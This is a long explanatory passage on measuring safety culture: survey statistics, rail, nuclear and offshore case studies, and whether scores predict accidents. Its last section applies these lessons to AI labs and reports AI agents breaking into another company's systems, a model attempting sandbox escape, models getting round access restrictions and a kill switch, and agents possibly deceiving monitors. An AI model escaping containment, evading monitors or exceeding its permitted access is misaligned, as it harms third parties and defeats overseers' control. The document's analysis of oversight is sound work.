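Assessors usually combine several questions into one score, which makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing. The usual check is internal consistency, which means that people who answer one question favourably tend to answer the others favourably as well. The common measure is Cronbach's alpha. For questions with similar variances, it is approximately

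α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Six questions with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.80. But thirty questions with an average correlation of only 0.12 give the same alpha, so a long questionnaire can look consistent even if its questions have little in common. In the first NOSACQ-50 study, the seven scales had between four and nine questions each, and alphas from 0.71 to 0.87.

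Factor analysis checks whether the questions fall into the groups their designers intended. Researchers usually begin with an exploratory analysis, which looks for clusters of answers, and then use a confirmatory one to test whether a proposed set of clusters fits. Curcuruto did this in *Safety Climate In High Safety Maturity Organisations* with 880 participants from four Italian companies and arrived at eight dimensions and 60 questions.

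The clusters often differ from what the designers expected. Before their first study, Kines and colleagues asked six people with no background in safety research to match each question to a dimension. On average, they matched only 52% of the questions as intended. The researchers later found that answers about workers' priority for safety correlated at 0.91 with answers about their refusal to accept risk, so they merged the two dimensions. Reporting them as separate strengths would have counted the same strength twice.

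These tests also have to be repeated for a new language or kind of workplace. NFA asks for at least 150 completed questionnaires when someone tests a new translation of NOSACQ-50. A company that writes its own 20 questions and surveys 60 people can't do much of this testing, so it would be wiser to report each question separately than to combine the answers into a "trust index".

### Testing whether people agree

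Even good questions produce a misleading average if the people who answered them disagree. Five people who all choose 3 on a five-point scale have the same mean as five who choose 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but only the first group has a shared view. The usual measure of within-group agreement is

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the group's answers and σ² is the variance that random answers would have. If people picked each of five points equally often, σ² would be 2. An r_wg of 1 means that everybody gave the same answer, and 0 means that the answers vary as much as random ones. It can even be negative if people cluster at the two ends. On a four-point scale such as NOSACQ-50's, σ² is 1.25 instead.

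Suppose that an AI lab asks 100 employees whether safety concerns can delay a launch, with 5 as the most favourable answer:

| Group | Number | Mean | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 20 | 2.1 | 0.49 | about 0.75 |
| Product staff | 80 | 4.2 | 0.49 | about 0.75 |
| Everyone | 100 | 3.78 | 1.20 | about 0.40 |

The overall variance is larger because it includes the distance between each department's mean and the company's mean: 0.49 + 0.2 × (2.1 − 3.78)² + 0.8 × (4.2 − 3.78)², or about 1.20. Researchers often want an r_wg of at least 0.70 before they average answers. That threshold is a convention, but both departments meet it and the company as a whole clearly doesn't.

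The main finding is that product staff are confident that safety concerns can delay a launch, while safety staff mostly think they can't. The overall mean of 3.78 looks comfortable, but it reflects hardly anyone's view. Records of recent launches could show which department is right.

A low r_wg shows that people disagree, but not which groups disagree with each other. The split could be between departments, sites, shifts or levels of seniority. The assessor should choose a few plausible groupings before seeing the answers, since anyone who tries thirty will probably find a split by chance.

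The intraclass correlation ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between groups rather than within them. Kines and colleagues calculated it for 34 building sites, and it ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 across the seven scales. The site therefore made a real difference, but most of the variation was between people on the same site. For safety motivation, which is a personal matter, ICC(1) was only 0.04.

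ICC(2) estimates how reliable a group's mean is, and it depends on how many people answered:

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Here k is the number of people per group. With about 16 people per site, an ICC(1) of 0.19 gives an ICC(2) of 0.79, so the site means were fairly reliable on that scale. With five people per group, the ICC(2) would be 0.54, or 0.30 at the study's lowest ICC(1) of 0.08. A team of five may be large enough to protect its members' anonymity but too small to be ranked reliably by its mean.

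High agreement can also be misleading, because averaging several questions before calculating r_wg reduces the variance and inflates the result. NFA's *Interpreting the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire NOSACQ-50 results* gives a variance of 0.26 for 73,976 workers' scores on the first dimension, which combines nine questions. Putting that variance into the formula for a single question would give an r_wg of 0.79, even though most of these workers have never met. Assessors should use the version of r_wg for scales with several questions, or test each question separately.

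### Reporting the answers

As a rule of thumb, NFA calls a NOSACQ-50 score above 3.30 good and one below 2.70 low, with "great need of improvement". It also says that any score above 2.5, the middle of the scale, is in principle positive. A score of 2.6 is therefore both low and positive under NFA's guidelines, so a company and its critics could each cite them.

NFA recommends that companies compare their results with its international database only out of curiosity, because the companies in it wanted to be measured and many already manage safety actively. It prefers comparing each department with the rest of its own company, and it describes the results as a tool for dialogue, not a "grade book".

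Survey results should be reported separately for managers and workers. In NFA's database, managers and supervisors score higher than workers on all seven dimensions, for example 3.28 against 3.07 on management's priority for safety. Baker's panel found the same kind of gap at BP's refineries. A modest gap is therefore normal, and an assessor should focus more on whether it is unusually wide or has grown.

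Jagtman and colleagues tried several ways of showing their results. They first drew lines between the average scores for different statements, but readers saw trends in the slopes, which meant nothing because the statements were in arbitrary order. Managing directors found the slides overwhelming and wanted two or three pages of numbers. Averages also hid dissent. At one operating company, the statement about having enough opportunities to make safety suggestions averaged 3.67 out of 5, which looks positive, but 49 of 146 people had not agreed with it.

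The researchers therefore put a star next to any statement that more than a quarter of staff did not agree with. The rule is easy to explain, but it starred four of the five statements on skills and communication at that company and all five at another, so it did little to show which problem was most urgent. It also treats "unsure" as disagreement. Showing how many people chose each answer would take more space but avoid both problems.

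Breaking survey results down by business unit can also reveal problems that a single company-wide figure would hide. At the company with five stars, one unit had lower scores than the others and produced many of the worst comments, which suggested that people feared the consequences of filing a safety report.

Total scores can also lead companies to fix the wrong problems. A company that scores 4 for training and 2 for fatigue can raise its average by improving training while its pilots remain just as tired.

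### Following up with interviews

Interviews can change how a survey result is interpreted. Employees in the aviation group complained that they lacked essential protective equipment. Interviews showed that managers had been working for some time on which equipment to buy but hadn't told the crews. The company still had a problem, but it needed a different remedy than if managers had been unwilling to pay for the equipment.

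People who agree to an interview may be unusual too. DNV GL, a consultancy that assesses other companies' safety culture, assessed its own in 2015. *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture* (Perry, Hannevik and Grøndahl, 2016) reports that 72% of employees answered a survey run by an outside firm. The project team then invited 269 people from the highest- and lowest-scoring regions of two business areas to speak with DNV GL's own interviewers, but only 54 took part. Some of the others were away and some were uncomfortable speaking English, but the authors accept that some may not have wanted to discuss safety openly with a colleague.

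The interviewers thought that those who did come were generally frank, and that sharing the company's language had helped. But the interviewers were poorly placed to judge frankness, because someone hiding a concern from a colleague will try not to show it. One interviewer handed an interview to someone else because he knew the person too well to be objective. Using colleagues seems reasonable where people trust each other, but if the survey suggests fear, outsiders should do the interviews.

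### The Norwegian rail assessment

*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) gives an unusually clear account of a survey and interviews that produced conflicting results. In 2009 the Norwegian rail regulator renewed the safety authorisation of the National Rail Administration, which ran the country's tracks, on condition that it improved its safety management and culture. The administration hired DNV (later DNV GL) to assess it in 2010 and again in 2011. Both times, DNV used one questionnaire for managers and another for employees. It also held more than 200 interviews across the two assessments, each lasting about 70 minutes.

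In 2010, 74% of those asked replied, and employees rated the reporting of problems quite highly. In interviews, they said they reported technical faults and incidents involving other organisations, but not their own mistakes or their colleagues', because reporting a colleague seemed disloyal and they feared punishment. The high scores may still have been sincere, because someone who reports every broken signal can honestly say that reporting works well.

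In the managers' questionnaire, questions that contained the word "safety" got high scores, while the scores for related questions without the word were lower and much more varied. When DNV asked managers why, one said that the word made their "organisational reflexes kick in". Such a reflex would also produce a high r_wg, because everybody would give the same approved answer. An assessor can guard against this by leaving out the word "safety" and asking, for example, what happens when a job runs late.

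DNV concluded that people in the administration thought of safety as something they already had, thanks to their rules and barriers. When an interviewer asked what would cause the next big rail accident in Norway, one person answered that it would have to be something in nature. As DNV was finishing the first interviews, a simple misunderstanding caused a set of empty freight wagons to run away from a yard in Oslo and into the harbour area, killing three people. A single accident cannot confirm DNV's diagnosis, even though the timing makes it look prophetic.

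After the first report, the administration held one-day safety workshops for all employees and pushed hard for more incident reporting. In the second half of 2011, nearly 80% of those asked to take the survey replied, and scores were significantly higher on almost every dimension for both managers and employees. Reported incidents had also risen sharply. A company with only these figures would probably have announced that its culture had improved.

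DNV concluded that the safety culture had not changed, despite the higher survey scores. Apart from some managers, most interviewees struggled to name a change in daily work that could explain the scores, and they described the same reluctance to report mistakes as before. The extra reports came mainly from merging several sources into one database. The scores had also risen evenly, although the administration had concentrated on learning from incidents and should have improved most there. DNV thought the higher scores were an encouraging response by employees to the attention managers now gave to safety.

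How evenly scores rise across dimensions is a useful clue to whether people answered each question separately. When Olsen surveyed a Norwegian hospital twice, two years apart, three dimensions improved, two got worse and five did not change significantly. An uneven result like that suggests that people did answer the questions separately, though it doesn't explain why their answers changed.

DNV's reading warrants some caution. DNV had not expected the culture to change so quickly, and its interviewers may have listened for evidence that it hadn't. It also sells assessments that include interviews, so its advice never to rely on questionnaires alone suits its business. But the advice rests on specific contradictions that another assessor could check, such as the fact that nobody had filed reports about colleagues' mistakes.

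The interviews also revealed a possible improvement that no one could have identified from the scores. A dispatcher had nearly cleared two trains to run towards each other on a single track. Several employees said that his boss would normally have called him in and told him not to do it again. This time the administration investigated why the mistake had been easy to make, and found that the correct procedure was scattered across several documents and the control room's screens were poorly designed.

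## Whether survey scores predict accidents

At the Norwegian rail administration, survey scores rose although interviewers found little change in how people worked. Such scores would still be useful if they predicted accidents, which researchers call having predictive validity. Workplaces with better scores do tend to have somewhat fewer injuries, but few studies surveyed people before the injuries happened, and there is hardly any evidence about catastrophes.

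### The link with injuries

Researchers usually report the link between survey scores and injuries as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with better scores had fewer injuries, and 0 means there was no such pattern. In 2009 Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies in a meta-analysis. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, then separated the studies in which the survey came first from those in which the injuries came first.

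| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Results pooled | Total sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' ratings and their self-reported safe behaviour | Christian | 30 | 14,787 | 0.47 |
| Individuals' ratings and self-reported accidents or injuries | Christian | 24 | 25,768 | −0.13 |
| Individuals' ratings and recorded accidents or injuries | Christian | 4 | 1,920 | −0.20 |
| Group averages and recorded accidents or injuries | Christian | 11 | 360 | −0.42 |
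| Injuries first, group averages later | Beus | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
| Group averages first, injuries later | Beus | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |

The largest figure is the least useful because it comes from studies in which the same people rated the safety climate and reported their own conduct. An employee who likes the company, or who gives the approved answer, will score well on both.

Recorded injuries avoid that problem. Christian and colleagues found that the link between survey scores and injuries was, if anything, larger when researchers used medical or official records instead of workers' own reports. If a rosy outlook had produced the whole link, it should have been smaller with records. Few studies allowed this comparison, but it suggests that the link is real.

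Group averages also predict accidents better than individual ratings do. One person's rating partly reflects their temperament, and averaging evens out such differences between people. Most people have no injury in a given year whatever the safety climate, but a group is large enough for some injuries to occur.

Even so, a correlation of −0.24 is modest. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, a workplace with a below-average score would have about a 58% chance of an above-average injury rate, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

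Unreported injuries may hide part of the link between survey scores and accidents. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that American workers leave up to two thirds of injuries unreported, partly because they fear discipline. Suppose staff at an open site report 9 of their 10 injuries, while staff at a site where they fear discipline report 7 of 20. The second site would have the better injury record and probably the worse survey score, so the survey would look wrong even though it had ranked the sites correctly.

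*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), a third meta-analysis, covered the working environment more broadly, pooling 203 samples with 186,440 people. The job demand that mattered most for safety varied by industry, but a supportive environment consistently explained the most variation. This is a good reason to ask about supervisors and colleagues, although support covers more than the priority given to safety.

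### Which came first

Many studies compared survey scores with injuries from the months before the survey. Researchers usually treated the safety climate as the cause, but injuries can also change the climate. A worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger may well rate management lower. The score would then reflect earlier accidents, which the company could already find in its own injury log.

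Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later group scores slightly better than group scores predicted later injuries. They called the difference very small, and it could easily be due to chance. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis had found a stronger link in studies that measured accidents after the survey, though it mixed individual ratings with group averages. The influence most plausibly runs both ways. To show that a survey helps forecast injuries, researchers would need to show that it improves on a forecast from past injuries alone.

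How well scores predicted injuries also varied widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between a group's score and its later injuries could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better score may not go with fewer injuries. The correlation weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, and the average period was only about nine months. Scores may therefore be a poor way to forecast a disaster that might happen once in decades.

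Management's commitment to safety was the only topic whose scores correlated fairly consistently with later injuries across settings, with a correlation of −0.30. Better scores for safety procedures and for communication were followed by slightly more injuries, though each of these two results comes from only four samples and may be due to chance. A total score combines such topics, so it can hide differences between them.

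Questions about how dangerous the job is cause a different problem. A roofer who calls the work dangerous is right, even at a very careful company. Beus and colleagues found that such questions, which they do not count as part of safety climate, inflated the link between survey scores and past injuries. If an assessor uses such a questionnaire to compare roofers with office staff, the scores will predict injuries simply because roofing is more dangerous than office work.

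### Nuclear plants, one year on

Injuries are a poor guide to process safety, as BP's refineries showed, so a study of how well reactors run is more relevant to large accidents. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those operating. About 100 people at each site received an invitation, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The researchers compared each site's mean score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. An asterisk marks the correlations that they reported as statistically significant:

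| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| All inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Inspection findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
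| Concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Persistent themes in inspection findings | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The first three correlations were significant in both years. Of the 22 in the table, 13 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. So the survey measured something real about how the plants were run. But the set of measures it correlated with changed from one year to the next, and the individual correlations are imprecise. With 63 sites, the correlation of −0.27 with shutdowns in 2011 is compatible with true values from about −0.02 to −0.49.

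The worker accident rate did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. Someone who validated this survey against injuries alone would probably have called it a failure and missed its link with reactor shutdowns.

Two of the survey's nine topics show how much the choice of question matters. Sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more concerns reported to the NRC in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. Scores for personal responsibility, which included the statement "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were hardly related to most of the measures and averaged 6.54 out of 7. Nearly everybody agrees with a statement like that, so the answers can't be used to tell good plants from bad ones.

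The study does not show that the survey can forecast a plant's performance. A plant with trouble in 2010 probably had trouble in 2011, and its staff knew about it when they answered. Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the score improved on a forecast based on the plant's earlier performance. Some of their measures also depend on inspectors' judgements, which a plant's reputation could influence. The researchers warn that a single survey cannot establish cause and effect, and that nobody has established a score above which a culture counts as healthy.

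### The Snorre Alpha blowout

Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, is a well-known case against culture surveys. Researchers surveyed its safety culture in 2003, and in November 2004 its crew lost control of a well. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) describes how the platform had passed from Saga to Norsk Hydro to Statoil within four years, along with its well records. Some of those records were hard to find by the time Statoil's planners needed them.

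The well had holes in its steel casing, which Saga had covered with a long inner pipe. Statoil had plugged the well after it failed a pressure test, and wanted to drill a new path from it. Planners decided that the crew should pierce the plug before pulling out the inner pipe. This order made one tool easier to guide, but the crew would then be uncovering the holes after opening a connection to high-pressure gas. The planners did not think through how the two steps would interact.

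A meeting about the risks was due on 19 November. The rig finished its previous job two days early, so work on the well began on the 19th and the meeting never took place. Wackers and Coeckelbergh also report that employees' critical remarks about controlling the well were suppressed.

As the crew pulled the pipe, it drew gas up the well. The gas escaped through the holes, blew craters in the seabed near the platform's anchors and surrounded the platform, but it didn't ignite. Most of the staff left by helicopter. About 35 stayed behind, restored the main power in breach of safety rules, and pumped heavy mud into the well until the flow stopped.

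Antonsen, a Norwegian researcher, later compared the 2003 survey with two investigations of the blowout. According to *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), he found that the survey had failed to predict the problems and that its results were the reverse of the investigators' findings. He concluded that such surveys have little predictive value.

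Several things could explain the mismatch. The survey used five-point answers, which Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues consider too coarse to capture how people work. Respondents may have described the values they were supposed to hold, as the rail managers did when a question contained the word "safety". Conditions may also have changed after Statoil took over in 2003 and then put drilling under a new contractor. Finally, people on the platform may have answered accurately about their own work, while the danger came from planners onshore. The offshore drilling staff had little part in planning the job, although some knew about the holes.

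A defender of the survey can argue instead that hindsight misled the investigators. The recovery gives this view some support, because Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit it to the crew's skill, their trust in each other and their regular emergency exercises. If the survey had given the platform high marks for teamwork, those marks might have been right.

Hindsight cannot explain all of the investigators' findings, however. The cancelled meeting and the order in which the crew pierced the plug and pulled the pipe are on record. We don't know how often Statoil's planners skipped a risk meeting for a job that ended well. If they often did, the investigators had found a real habit that the survey missed, though it usually did no harm. We can infer little about the culture in 2003 if this was the only time.

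### Other surveys taken shortly before an accident

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues report a second mismatch, at a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013. Weeks after a culture assessment, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. To avoid the vagueness of five-point scales, the assessment had staff read five descriptions of a workplace, in random order, for each of 28 topics and choose the one most like their own. Their answers suggested that the squadron's culture was very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in handling rule-breaking. The accident investigators named both as causes.

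The researchers conclude that if the assessment had any predictive value, it pointed in the opposite direction to its findings. One accident, or two counting Snorre Alpha, is far too little evidence for that conclusion. If surveys forecast serious accidents as well as they forecast injuries in the studies that Beus and colleagues pooled, about 42% of workplaces with above-average accident rates would have above-average survey scores. Two workplaces with above-average accident rates would then both have above-average scores 18% of the time, compared with 25% if the survey were useless. The two cases therefore hardly help to distinguish a weak survey from a useless one. Researchers are also more likely to write up a surprising mismatch between scores and accidents than an unsurprising match.

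The squadron's result also depended on how the researchers summarised it. They used the most common answer to each question. On one question, 32% chose a description in which people also broke rules for operational advantage. That looks like a warning, but a summary based on the most common answers leaves it out. Only 31 of 76 people had replied to the survey.

In March 2010 Lloyd's Register, a British company that inspects ships and rigs, surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. It judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, but many of the crew said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The next month the well blew out and 11 people died. As at Texas City, it is hard to know how much weight to give the crew's answers as a warning without answers from rigs that never had a blowout.

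### Too few catastrophes to test a score

Following more sites would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose that an industry has one major accident per 1,000 site-years, where a site-year is one site operating for one year. Researchers who follow 100 sites for ten years should expect one accident. If those sites are twice as dangerous as normal, they should expect two. The probabilities overlap heavily:

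| Major accidents in ten years | Normal risk | Doubled risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

Two accidents would multiply the odds that the risk is doubled rather than normal by only about 1.5. Even with no accidents, a doubled risk would remain quite possible.

Testing a survey is harder still, because researchers have to compare two groups. If half the sites had low scores and twice the accident risk of the other half, researchers would need roughly 70 major accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At these rates, that would take more than 45,000 site-years, or over 450 years for 100 sites, and the survey scores would be long out of date. Waiting for the accidents would also be indefensible, since the survey is meant to prevent them.

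Morrow and colleagues handled this problem in the standard way, by studying smaller, more frequent events such as unplanned shutdowns. The argument then has two links, one from the score to the smaller events and one from those events to a catastrophe. If each link had a correlation of 0.3 in magnitude, and the score were related to catastrophes only through the smaller events, the correlation between score and catastrophe would be just 0.09 in magnitude. Researchers can measure the first link, but the second is hard to measure because catastrophes are so rare. Engineers may still have good physical reasons to believe in the second link. For example, a refinery that keeps overfilling its towers is clearly closer to an explosion than one that doesn't.

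### What a score can support

Survey scores are still useful for less ambitious purposes than predicting accidents. They are most reliable for comparing groups that do similar work, provided enough people replied and members of each group gave broadly similar answers. If one of six maintenance teams scores far below the others on management's commitment to safety, an assessor has good reason to visit that team first.

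Scores can also show change over time. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* recommends regular assessments partly because they let managers notice and reinforce slow changes. A change in scores may reflect only a change in how people answer, as Rolfsen described at the rail administration, so it needs checking against other records. EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide* (2023), from an American group of energy contractors, describes an organisation that ran the same survey in 2017 and 2020, found significant improvement in several categories, and compared the results with its performance indicators.

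Some critics would drop questionnaires altogether. *A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training* (Cram, 2015) argues that they have significant flaws and that companies can model their safety culture from data they can record anyway. This would avoid interrupting staff and prevent them from simply giving the approved answers. But Cram tested only whether his training tool taught volunteers to spot cultural problems, not whether the recorded data predicted accidents. Records also leave out whatever people are afraid to report.

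Interviewers can also draw good questions from survey answers. On the Deepwater Horizon, an interviewer could have asked which reports had led to reprisals and what had happened to the people who made those reports.

A high survey score is not enough to show that a major accident is unlikely. A company that averages 4.5 out of 5 might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, or 1 in 100, and nobody has followed enough companies with such scores to know which. Analysts have to estimate that chance from the technology, the safeguards and the record of smaller failures.

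## Whether lessons from high-hazard industries fit AI labs

At a refinery, analysts can estimate the risk of an explosion from the technology, the safeguards and a long record of smaller failures. AI labs have a short record and change their technology every few months, so an assessor there may have to rely more on evidence about the organisation. People disagree about whether the indicators used for reactors, railways and aircraft also work at a lab, and even about what a major accident at a lab would be.

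### The argument for borrowing from older industries

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports at OpenAI, where he oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the safety framework, the company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

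David Robinson wants AI labs to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. At an airport, other safeguards should catch the mistake before it hurts anyone, but he thinks AI has no such infrastructure yet.

Applied to the diagnosis of safety culture, the argument runs as follows:

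1. AI labs run hazardous operations.
2. Weaknesses in the organisation let through errors that it could have stopped.
3. Older industries have learned to detect such weaknesses before an accident.
4. The same indicators should therefore help at AI labs.

Robinson's essay mainly supports the first two steps. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his newsletter, thezvi, along with a reply from Joshua Achiam, who called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Achiam had been OpenAI's chief futurist but has left, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Robinson could speak only for the colleagues he had met, but OpenAI could easily check the claim against its staff records.

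OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. These measures are relevant, but they don't address the complaint about missing expertise.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make an academic version of the argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance.) They list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned, including the dangers of constant rush and of refusing to hear bad news. Like the Chester investigators, they do not compare their cases with organisations that had the same habits and did not fail. Some of the evidence is also thin. For example, they mention that Meta's chief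 operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", which might have been a joke. A former employee's testimony that Meta ignored its own research on teenage girls' mental health is more serious evidence.

### What the hazard is

Labs can already harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test of its agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of them coordinated and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson's greater fear is that people will be unable to shut down a system with its own agenda, although he told WBOI he thought this was still a little way off.

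Kroll and colleagues reject that framing of the risk. They study harm from AI products in use, such as a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers worried about bias, but they measured how ill people were by what their care had cost. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. A culture survey would presumably have shown that the developers cared about bias, but it would not have detected the error.

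Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* suggests that this disagreement matters little for policy, because reckless conduct calls for much the same response whatever the ultimate danger. The same is partly true of diagnosing safety culture, since an assessor can judge whether a lab properly isolated a test environment without having a view on whether machines will escape human control.

The disagreement matters more when the assessor has to decide which small failures are warnings. Engineers can trace the path from an overfilled refinery tower to an explosion. In January 2023, safety engineers from other fields, AI researchers and lawyers met at a workshop. Its white paper, CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, named defining a "safe" AI system as the first problem to overcome, and said this was difficult because malfunctions and longer-term effects are hard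 to predict. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, but Robinson and Kroll's group still mean different things by an AI accident.

Labs do have the advantage of many small failures to study. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. A lab can arrange the roughly 7,700 runs of each model needed to distinguish that rate from 1.0%, whereas a comparable test of refinery explosions would take centuries.

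However, the escape rate measures the model's behaviour, and it depends on how strongly the test pressures the model to escape. The evidence about the lab's culture comes from what the lab did after seeing the rate. Nobody has measured how the rate of escape attempts in tests relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

### Whether the organisation is at fault

Robinson says that relying on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". His examples include the Hugging Face attack and a model that got round restrictions on its internet access. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports another, a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

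In such failures, the lab may have left out a safeguard that any competent security engineer would have recommended, perhaps because a launch was close, or the model may have found a weakness that nobody knew about. Only the missing safeguard is clear evidence of a poor safety culture. For each incident, an assessor should therefore ask whether a known measure would have stopped it, who had proposed that measure, and why it was missing.

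Redundancy also works differently when the hazard can look for gaps. A tired mechanic isn't trying to get his mistake past the next inspector, but an AI agent that can get out of a sandbox may also be skilled enough to deceive the monitor outside it. Perrow's warning about backup equipment therefore applies here too, because the same skill could defeat both safeguards.

Nuclear security may be a better model than nuclear safety for some of a lab's work, because its guards and barriers have to stop people who are trying to get past them. The IAEA already has a guide to assessing nuclear security culture, and security specialists would have relevant experience, as would reactor operators.

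### What older industries had that labs lack

The third premise is only partly true. Survey results have predicted injuries only weakly, and researchers have had little chance to test whether they predict catastrophes. Older industries also had several advantages when they developed their methods.

One difference is how fast the technology changes. The air traffic controllers and carrier crews in the Berkeley studies worked with technology that had changed slowly for decades. Robinson oversaw 12 launches in at most three and a half years, an average of at least one every three and a half months. The Norwegian rail administration's two culture assessments were about a year apart, long enough for three or four launches at that pace. By the time a lab acts on a survey, its staff may be responsible for a different system from the one they had when they answered it.

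Weick and Sutcliffe think their five processes matter most where people don't fully understand the technology. That is a good reason to keep asking the questions at an AI lab, but it isn't evidence that the answers predict accidents there.

Frequent change also makes normalisation of deviance harder to spot. At NASA, investigators could compare each launch with a written standard for the seals. A lab that rewrites its tests for every new model may never formally break a rule. It could have good reasons for this, so the assessor has to find out what prompted each change.

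Nuclear plants also have inspectors with legal powers. OpenAI's outside evaluators depend on the company's cooperation unless a law or contract guarantees them access. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that labs already face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents and that unsafe labs should shut down. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but courts usually act after the harm, and they don't produce the regular inspection findings that researchers compared with survey scores at nuclear plants.

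With the 63 sites in that study, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant by the usual standard. With six labs, it would have to exceed 0.81, and almost no correlations in safety culture research are that strong. Comparing labs will therefore provide very little evidence about which indicators work, however careful the comparison.

### Staff with shares and no union

Amtrak's track workers had a union that could urge them to refuse work without shunts. Employees of AI labs rarely belong to unions, and many own shares in the company. If an employee holds shares worth $2 million and a delayed launch would cut their value by 10%, speaking up could cost the employee $200,000 even if nobody retaliates. Shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster might make them worthless, but a delay would reduce their value immediately, while a disaster may never happen.

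A company can also attach conditions to shares. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave up shares worth 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Most people in his position would probably have signed. An assessor who heard no complaints from former staff would need to read their exit agreements before drawing any conclusion.

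Sought-after researchers at AI labs can find another job quickly, which gives them a kind of protection that many railway workers lack. However, the field has only a few large employers, and a former manager's reference may decide whether another lab hires someone. The later careers of people who objected are therefore useful evidence about a lab's safety culture, as they were at Boeing. Resignations are harder to interpret because people in a fast-growing industry change jobs often.

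Lab staff are also less exposed to the danger than many workers in older industries. Pilots are on the aircraft they fly and track workers stand beside the rails, but the intrusion in July harmed a different company. This distance could make lab staff less attentive, though personal exposure does not always make people careful. The head of OceanGate piloted his own submersible and still fired the man who raised doubts about its hull.

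### When AI does part of the work

Interviews and surveys reach only people, so they cover less of a lab's work as AI systems do more of it. An assessor needs to know what share of the lab's code and research comes from AI, and how the lab estimated that share.

Even if AI did a large share of the work, interviews would still have some use as long as people set priorities and approved the results. But approval can become a formality. If a reviewer has eight hours a day and the number of daily changes rises from 10 to 40, the time for each falls from 48 minutes to 12. Kroll and colleagues note that people make poor backups for automation because they become complacent and lose track of what is happening. Their example is the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

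An assessor at a lab should ask reviewers when they last rejected an AI system's work, and check their answers against a sample of approved changes. Detailed logs could make this check easier than observing a night shift at a refinery.

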